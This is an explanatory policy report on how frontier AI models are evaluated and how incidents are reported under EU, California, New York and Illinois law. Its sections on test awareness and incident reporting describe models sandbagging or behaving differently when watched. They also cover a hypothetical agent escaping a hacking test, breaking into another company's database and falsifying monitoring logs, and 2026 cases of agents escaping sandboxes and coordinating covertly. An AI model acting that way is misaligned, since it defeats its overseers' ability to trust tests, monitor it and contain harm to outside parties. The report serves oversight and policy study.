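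Some researchers would rather replace compute with a measure closer to capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects algorithmic improvements that a count of operations misses. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss abilities that a developer adds later, which have to be detected by testing the finished model.

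## Model evaluations: from laboratory tests to legal duties and audits

A dangerous-capability evaluation estimates whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they test a safer, similar task and judge how much they can learn from the results. Anthropic published a clear example in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), a report of test results released with the two models that May.

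### From a threat to a decision

Evaluators start by choosing a threat. Anthropic's was a person with basic scientific training who uses a model to obtain a biological weapon. The choice of person matters because evaluators compare what that person could do with and without the model. Answers that a virology professor already knows add little danger, but the same answers could make a large difference to a student.

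Next they build a task that stands in for the threat. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had one of the two models. Graders scored the plans against a list of key steps. The trial measured uplift, the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. Making a weapon takes much more than a good plan, and the trial did not test whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

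Evaluators also have to draw out the model's best performance, a step they call elicitation. A released model refuses most requests about weapons, so testing it would mainly measure its refusals. Somebody may bypass those refusals or steal the model, so Anthropic gave participants versions with the safeguards removed. Evaluators can also give a model better prompts, tools, further training, or more time and attempts.

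The number of attempts alone can change a result substantially. If a model solves a task on one try in five and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. One laboratory could therefore report 20% and another 67% for the same model. The higher figure is the relevant one if an attacker could recognise a correct answer.

Anthropic then compared the results with limits it had set in advance, using a rough estimate of how many extra deaths a given uplift might cause. It considered an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable and 5 or more a significant additional risk. The control group scored 25% on average. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.7, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53. The groups were small and the scores within them varied widely, so these ratios are imprecise.

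Finally, the developer has to decide how to respond to the results. Opus 4's result of 2.53 was just on the safe side of the lower limit. Anthropic considered this trial together with its other tests and concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the dangerous level. It therefore released Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters against weapons-related requests and stronger security for the model's weights. It released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary rules. A less cautious company could have treated 2.53 as a pass, and no law in force at the time would have stopped it.

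### How the idea reached legislators

Tests like this were rare at the start of 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examine whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Two papers published that spring and summer proposed to make such testing routine.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel et al., 2023) distinguished two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or resists control. The paper proposed using the results to inform decisions about training, release, security and disclosure. Its list of dangerous capabilities included cyberattacks, weapons acquisition, manipulation and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is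 in training, under evaluation or in use. Shevlane and his co-authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups, so the idea had support inside the companies from the beginning.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues argued for making tests a legal requirement because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly once they are out. They proposed safety standards under which a developer would assess risks before release, allow outside scrutiny, base the release decision on the results and keep monitoring the model afterwards. A regulator would need information from developers and enforcement powers, perhaps including licensing. Bas referred the EU negotiators to this paper that October.

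The companies acted before any legislature did. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under all three, if tests show that a model has a certain ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Nobody knew when a dangerous ability would arrive, so this approach helped both companies and regulators by letting a company say beforehand how it would respond.

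Governments meanwhile acquired some ability to test models themselves. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The British and American governments also announced AI safety institutes there. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. CSIS counts 20 signatories and suggests that the light touch of the text reflected weeks of negotiation with the companies. Both governments later dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary agreements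 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release.

The frameworks made legislation easier, as Kingdon's theory would predict. By 2025 a legislator who proposed mandatory safety frameworks could answer doubts about feasibility and cost by pointing to companies that already had them. In SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature declared that the major developers had already established published frameworks as a best practice, but that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient.

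In Europe, two people who had proposed mandatory evaluations also helped draft the detailed rules for them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, co-authored the 2023 paper on extreme risks, and Anderljung worked on both papers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Bengio as chair of one of the working groups behind its safety chapter and Anderljung as vice-chair of another. This overlap is much firmer evidence of influence than a resemblance in wording, though it does not show which clauses either of them wrote, and many other people worked on the text.

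### What the laws require

The enacted laws differ in who runs the tests, who sees the results and what follows from a bad one.

| Law | Who runs the test | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | The provider; under the Code also independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets summaries at most | Under the Code, more safeguards and a new assessment before release; fines under the Act |
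| California SB 53 | The developer; outside testers optional | The public, in summary, when the model comes out | The developer must follow its own framework; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | The developer must follow its own framework; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The developer; an independent auditor checks compliance every year from 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | The developer must follow its own framework; up to $1 million, then $3 million |

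Article 55 of the EU AI Act keeps the evaluation duty from the November 2023 draft by the Council of the European Union almost word for word, but only for models with systemic risk. It adds adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues sorted the 25 requirements in the final Act and found that most concern disclosure. For a model without systemic risk, the only duty beyond disclosure concerns copyright.

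This narrowing spared small developers an expensive duty, but the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold partly because of evaluation results that its provider has no duty to produce. Officials therefore have to learn about a dangerous ability from somebody else, such as the scientific panel, a rival laboratory or the press. This gap matters more than it did in 2023 because capable models increasingly fall below the threshold.

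Article 55 does not specify when or how a provider must test. Recital 114 calls for evaluation in particular before a model first goes on the market, through internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance in some other way.

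Under the Code a provider writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. During development the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points, which it may define by elapsed time, by training compute or by how many people have access to the model. Before release it carries out a full assessment:

1. It identifies the systemic risks, which must include the four that the Code names.
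2. It analyses each one, with model evaluations among the methods.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria and risk tiers from its own framework.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

The provider must also send the AI Office a report on the model before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This shows a regulator the reasoning behind a release, which no American state gets to see. But the provider still decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that decision, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

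The Code's strictest requirements concern the quality of the tests. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises them. Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what a likely misuser of the model could manage. They must also minimise deception by the model during the test. Anthropic's 2025 trial would satisfy much of this, since it removed the safeguards and gave participants time to use the model well, whereas a test that asked the released version a few questions would not.

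External testing caused the most argument. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reported that the first draft of the Code asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", with the AI Office itself among the possible testers. The final version still requires independent evaluators unless a provider has shown that its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or could not find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Companies objected that even this went beyond the Act, while Bengio said that they should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. The companies had a point about the text, because the recital treats external testing as one option. How much the exceptions matter will depend on how many qualified evaluators there are and how strictly the AI Office interprets "reasonable efforts".

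California's SB 53 does not require any particular test. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less need only publish basic facts, such as the intended uses of the model, and no test results.

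The consequences of a bad result therefore depend on what the company promised. If its framework says that it will not release a model above a certain limit, releasing one is a violation, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. If the framework promises only to review the matter, a review is enough. A developer may also change its framework, even to loosen a limit it finds inconvenient, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change. Having to publish the change mainly deters companies that care about their reputation. California's penalty is also small for firms of this size, whereas the European maximum for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would be $300 million.

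SB 1047 was stricter than SB 53 about timing as well as content. It would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before training began, whereas SB 53 mostly applies at release, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. According to the same analysis, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the deployment of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that standard whatever the company's framework said. SB 53 has no such rule, and the governor's amendments later brought New York's act close to California's. The absence of an outside standard is probably the largest loss between the 2023 papers and the American statutes. Anderljung and his co-authors wanted test results to govern release under standards set from outside, but the states settled for requiring companies to publish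 their own standards and follow them.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template, to which Illinois added an auditor requirement. Legislators had removed similar requirements from the California and New York bills before they passed.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* restricts who may be an auditor. The firm must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's outcome. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

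The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still keep its permitted redactions.

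The Illinois act does not require the auditor to decide whether the developer's limits are sensible or to repeat its tests. Had the act applied to Anthropic in 2025, an auditor could have checked that the company ran the weapons-planning trial as its framework described and that the right people reviewed the result, but would have had no duty to ask whether an uplift of 2.8 was a reasonable limit. Signatories to the European Code must assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate, as well as whether they have followed it, but they make this assessment themselves.

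A critical audit carries no automatic penalty, but it gives the attorney general evidence. If the developer has broken its own framework, the fine can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Under the act, Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own only if the federal regime requires equivalent independent audits.

### When a model suspects a test

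All of these laws assume that tests reveal something about how a model will behave in use. The oldest reason to doubt this is that testing methods are immature. Google raised the problem with EU negotiators in 2023, and the Code itself states that finding the best methods "remains an evolving challenge". Article 55 refers to standardised protocols, but developers still largely design their own tests, so their results are hard to compare.

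A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but when a model fails, the evaluators may have prompted it badly or stopped too early. Failure is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it gets weaker as attackers' techniques improve. Anthropic treated its inability to rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4 as a reason for stricter protection. A recital in the Code similarly applies the precautionary principle to risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data. The American statutes leave the treatment of this uncertainty to each company's framework.

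The newer doubt is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for human judges.

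The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases in a government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that the model voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and said that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

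A model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would anyway, but evaluators can no longer easily check. One way to check is to compare the runs in which the model suspects a test with those in which it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, a thousand runs leave only about forty for the second group. Those forty are probably unusual scenarios, and in some of them the model may have suspected a test without showing it.

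A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines some tests more than others. Tests of what a model tends to do are directly affected, because they rely on the model behaving as it would outside the test. Tests of what a model can do are more robust, because a model that solves a hard task has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the setting. Awareness undermines these tests only if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes both a model helping to build weapons and a model evading its developer's control, and the tests for loss of control are now the least reliable.

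Under each framework, a test result triggers a safeguard. If a model behaves well because it has identified a likely test, the reassuring result triggers no safeguard, and the developer truthfully publishes a good score. This weakens the legal duty without anyone breaking the law. SB 53 and the Illinois act forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that reported the good score but omitted that the model had identified a likely test might count as materially misleading, but both laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

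Defenders of evaluation have proposed several remedies, and the laws contain parts of them. One is to use outside testers, who have less reason than the developer to stop early or ask gentle questions. They help with poor elicitation, but they do not help much with a model's awareness of being tested if they can only type questions and read answers, because the model can detect signs of a test just as easily when outsiders run it.

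Deeper access to a model makes its awareness of being tested easier to detect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code entitles external evaluators to adequate access, for example to the model's activations (the internal signals it produces as it works), its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. With activations, a tester can look for test awareness that doesn't appear in the model's output, and can even suppress it. When Anthropic dampened the internal signals associated with being in a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is good evidence that test awareness can make results look better than they should, and it shows that a tester with enough access can partly correct for the effect. None of the three state laws gives outside testers a right to such access,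 although Illinois gives its auditor a right to documents.

A second remedy is to audit the process instead of trusting the result. An Illinois auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it ignored warnings from its own staff and whether anyone had the authority to delay a release. These findings are useful even when the test scores are not. But a company that carefully runs an uninformative test will pass, unless its framework commits it to checking for awareness. Much will depend on who the auditors are. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government the means to verify their claims. It concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment for this to work. Illinois will need similar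 expertise in evaluation by the time its audits begin.

The third remedy is to let independent researchers study models in real use after release. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended access for outside auditors and regretted that the AI Act left it out, although the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from large platforms. Such research cannot prevent harm on the first day, but it can catch behaviour that a model did not show under test. For the same reason, the Code requires providers to monitor their models after release and to take serious incidents into account when they reassess the risks.

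## Incident reporting: from aviation and medicine to AI law

Companies that monitor their models after release usually learn about failures first, and incident reporting rules require them to share some of what they know. Airlines and drug makers had such duties for decades before anyone proposed one for AI, and their experience shows which design choices matter.

### Aviation, medicines and computer networks

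On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA.

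Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, issues alerts about urgent hazards and puts the reports in a public database. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days normally avoids an FAA penalty, though the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

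Accident reporting is separate and compulsory. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident and of certain incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody was hurt. The Board investigates the cause but cannot make rules. It sends recommendations to the government, which must respond within 90 days and may reject them.

In the United States, a drug company has 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a side effect that is both serious and missing from the drug's label. It must report even if nobody has shown that the drug was the cause, and the report is not an admission that it was. Doctors and patients can also report directly. The FDA keeps their names confidential, publishes the data and looks for patterns. Most lead to a new warning on the label, but some lead to the drug's withdrawal. Bayer withdrew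 the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in August 2001, after reports had linked it to 31 American deaths from muscle breakdown. The system cannot measure how common a side effect is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

Cybersecurity rules require faster reporting. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers operators of important services such as power grids and hospitals. After a significant incident, they must send a national authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. They may report near misses voluntarily, and reporting does not by itself increase their liability.

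The deadlines differ because the reports have different uses. An authority that hears of a cyberattack within a day can warn the attacker's next targets, whereas the FDA needs many reports to detect a pattern. AI incidents can be of either kind. Harmful medical advice from a chatbot may, like a drug's side effect, become apparent only after many reports, but if an agent breaks into other companies' computers, a warning is needed within hours.

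### The case for reports about AI

Before any law required reports, researchers collected incidents from the press. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, began in 2020. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a monitor that automatically scans news articles for incidents. Its 2024 definitions distinguish an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly cause it. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that authorities in different countries can compare cases.

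These databases gave legislators a vocabulary and a growing list of examples, but they draw largely on news reports. Journalists can only write about what somebody outside the company has noticed, so they seldom cover a near miss that an engineer catches in time or a model's attempt to switch off monitoring in an internal test. In Kingdon's terms, the databases supplied an indicator for the problem stream, but a poor one, because a rising count may only mean that newspapers are writing more about AI.

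The OECD's work has had most influence on definitions and reporting forms. The European Commission (2025) aims to align with the OECD framework wherever possible in its draft guidelines on the AI Act's reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. The guidelines don't cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models, so the OECD's link to the rules for frontier AI is weaker.

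*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is the research closest to the older industries. Heim also co-wrote the 2024 defence of compute thresholds. The paper's definition of an incident covers events that "did or could have caused harm", so near misses count. It describes a reporting system along seven dimensions, including its goal, who submits and receives reports, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The paper came out in November 2025, after the Code of Practice and SB 53 were final, so it could affect how officials run those reporting systems but not how the duties are worded.

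*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, had more direct influence. It recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. It added that existing regulators could often act on incident reports without new powers over AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names the report in its findings and repeats its statement that reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of" AI.

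This is firm evidence that the report shaped the legislature's stated reasons. The report did not originate the reporting duty, because SB 1047 had already included one in 2024. The range of reportable incidents also narrowed as the idea became law. Medical adverse events include harm to a single patient, but SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which are much rarer.

### The duties compared

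Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers these models, and bind only the companies that sign it. The three American laws set their deadlines in the statute.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Near misses |
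|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | (a) Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; (b) serious cybersecurity breach; (c) death; (d) serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | (a) 2 days; (b) 5 days; (c) 10 days; (d) 15 days | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and other sensitive information | No separate report; data on related near misses belong in later reports on a serious incident |
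| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident, described below | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour reports as in California | Exempt from public records requests | As in California |
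| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same four | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | State emergency management agency and attorney general; 24-hour reports as in California | Exempt from public records requests | As in California |

The Commission could enforce the European reporting duty only from 2 August 2026, a year after it took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. California's duty began in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. Under both New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois act, the deadline runs from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. California's runs from "discovering" one, which gives a developer more room to investigate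 first.

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

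A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty under this definition to tell the state unless somebody was physically hurt. The European Code treats the same theft as a serious cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline.

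The 24-hour rule also has a gap. It applies when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent danger to life, but loss of control counts as one only after it has injured someone. Read literally, the laws do not require a developer to report a model that it can no longer control and expects to hurt people tomorrow, unless the model has also deceived the developer. A court might well read the text more broadly, and most developers would presumably call the police anyway.

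SB 1047 would have covered more incidents than SB 53. It would have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Such events included the escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the extension of the deadline from 72 hours to 15 days among the changes that made SB 53 acceptable. The loss of near-miss reporting matters more than the longer deadline. Aviation learned from near misses because they are far more common than crashes and can be studied before anyone dies.

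The European list is wider. A provider has two days to report a disrupted power grid and ten days to report a death. This order makes sense if the main purpose is to let authorities limit the damage, since they can still restore a power supply. Both deadlines run from when the provider learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model helped cause the incident.

Under the Code, providers report an incident in stages. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response. While the incident is unresolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks. It submits a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. The provider investigates its own incident, and no independent body like the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause.

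The laws also adopted only part of aviation's protection for those who report incidents. A recital in the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the states keep reports out of public records. But none of the four laws offers companies the kind of leniency the FAA gives pilots who report their own mistakes. In Illinois the report goes directly to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. A company that is unsure whether an incident qualifies therefore has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

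### One escape under four laws

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, when all four laws will be in force, an American developer finds that an agent has escaped from a hacking test. The agent used a flaw in the test network to reach the internet, entered another company's database and copied some passwords. Nobody is injured, and the clean-up costs $2 million. The agent runs on a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and is on sale in Europe. The developer has signed the Code.

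The Code requires the developer to send the AI Office an initial report by Saturday 6 March, because the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks. If the developer files that day and the incident is still unresolved, its next report is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June.

A company reluctant to report could make two arguments. The first is that Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its effects, such as death or damage to property, and does not list cybersecurity breaches. The Code adds that category, but it also states that the Act's definitions prevail. The second applies only if the model is not yet on the market, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers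 could dispute whether an accidental escape counts as such testing. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, so a signatory that kept quiet would depart from its own commitment whichever argument it used.

In California, New York and Illinois the developer would probably have nothing to report. The agent did not touch the model's weights or cause an injury, and $2 million is far below the $1 billion damage threshold. It exploited a flaw in the network without deceiving its developer. The state may still learn of the escape from the developer's regular summaries of risks from internal use, but perhaps three months later, and only if the developer assesses it as such a risk.

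Now suppose the agent also falsified the logs the developer used to watch it. This looks like deception to get around monitoring. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because the developer designed its test to provoke hacking, not lying. The developer would still have to decide whether the behaviour shows a *materially increased* catastrophic risk. If it decides the behaviour does, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by Thursday 4 March and its report to California by 16 March. The victim has no duty under these AI laws, although it can report to the states as a member of the public and may have duties under cybersecurity or data-protection law.

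### What the duties have produced so far

No public count of reports exists yet. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information, according to the law's reporting section on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The Code does not require the AI Office to publish a summary.

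The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were the first serious test of SB 53's reporting rules. The Governor of California's announcement of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Most of these cases resemble the example above, so most of them probably fell outside SB 53. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests, and found no attempt at concealment. If that is right, the deception trigger did not apply, and no other trigger comes close to applying.

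OpenAI's case is less clear. The evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board before some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents plainly got around a control. Under the statute, OpenAI is the first to judge whether they deceived it in doing so and whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. The duty to report may not have applied if the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, since SB 53 only encourages reports about smaller models.

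The public does not know whether either company also filed a confidential report. It learned about the break-ins from company statements, outside investigators and the press. The duties may still have worked, because confidential reports can be effective without anyone outside noticing. But the incidents of 2026 show that the American triggers, which legislators wrote for catastrophes, miss warning incidents like these.

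In response, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). An executive order of 18 September directed state agencies to draft recommendations on several subjects, including broader incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The resulting report, which the governor released in November, proposes expanding the reporting duty. The proposals are not yet law.

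More reports will also need more sorting. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, published eight days before the governor's announcement, lists the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape California's system for years. Triage means deciding which reports need action today, which need an investigation and which are useful only as data. An office that treats every report alike will either react too slowly to an escaped agent or waste experts' time on trivial faults. Besides its concern about too many reports, the Carnegie report warns that California must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

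Two members of its writing group connect this advice to practice. Kevin Wei wrote the 2025 design paper with Heim, and Michael Chen has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's reports. This kind of influence is less visible than changing a bill, but it may matter as much, because the statute lets the office decide how to sort the reports.

### Reports from outside the company

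In their 2024 analysis of the AI Act, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford objected that it takes incident reports only from developers. Their December 2023 proposal had called for adverse event reporting by others, such as users. They noted that the G7's voluntary code for AI developers and a recommendation by the US National AI Advisory Committee both included it. The FDA takes reports from doctors and patients for the same reason, since they see harms that the manufacturer does not see or would rather not record. Outside reports are a check on a company's decision about whether its own model was involved in an incident.

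The Code addresses part of the complaint. Signatories must search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. They must also tell users and other firms about direct channels for reporting to the company or the AI Office, "if available". The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises this as a requirement to let third parties report through clear channels, which overstates it somewhat, since the Code does not oblige the AI Office to open a channel. When a user reports to the company, the company also decides what happens next.

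The three American states went further by requiring a mechanism through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. Bommasani, who had criticized the European omission, was a lead writer of the California report that informed the first of these laws. The public channel is weaker than it looks, because officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, and the definition of an incident still excludes nearly everything an ordinary user would notice.

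Overload is the usual reason for caution about accepting reports from users. If a service has 500 million users and one in 100,000 reports a problem each year, officials receive 5,000 reports, or about 20 every working day, most of them about ordinary faults. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, even with only 5 to 15 providers under the strictest rules. The Code also lets a provider combine similar incidents in one report. Overload is a good reason for triage and a short form with specific factual questions, but a weaker reason for excluding users, since the FDA handles far more reports by searching for patterns instead of investigating each one.

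Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Companies will describe a failure candidly only if rivals, attackers and claimants' lawyers cannot read the description, so all four laws protect reports. NASA can publish pilots' accounts because there are so many pilots that an account without a name identifies nobody. With 5 to 15 providers, even an anonymous account of an unusual incident would often point to one company. The summaries the states plan to publish will probably have to be vague, and a vague summary would not have helped TWA's pilots in 1974. An authority could instead send the technical details of an escape privately to the other developers, as cybersecurity agencies do with attack methods, but none of the four laws requires this.

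## Brussels, 2021 to 2026: general-purpose models enter the AI Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 placed almost no duties on the developers of general-purpose models, a gap that experts pointed out that year. The compute threshold, evaluations and incident reports came later, and negotiators settled most of the rules for these models between October and December 2023.

### A law about uses

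The Commission's proposal sorted AI by intended use. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and left spam filters and most other software alone. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024).

A system's category depended on its "intended purpose", the use its provider had in mind. A language model that can draft contracts, answer medical questions and write software has no single intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare fitting such systems into the law to putting a square peg in a round hole. The proposal mentioned suppliers of "pre-trained models" only in a recital, under which they should cooperate with the companies that built products on their models.

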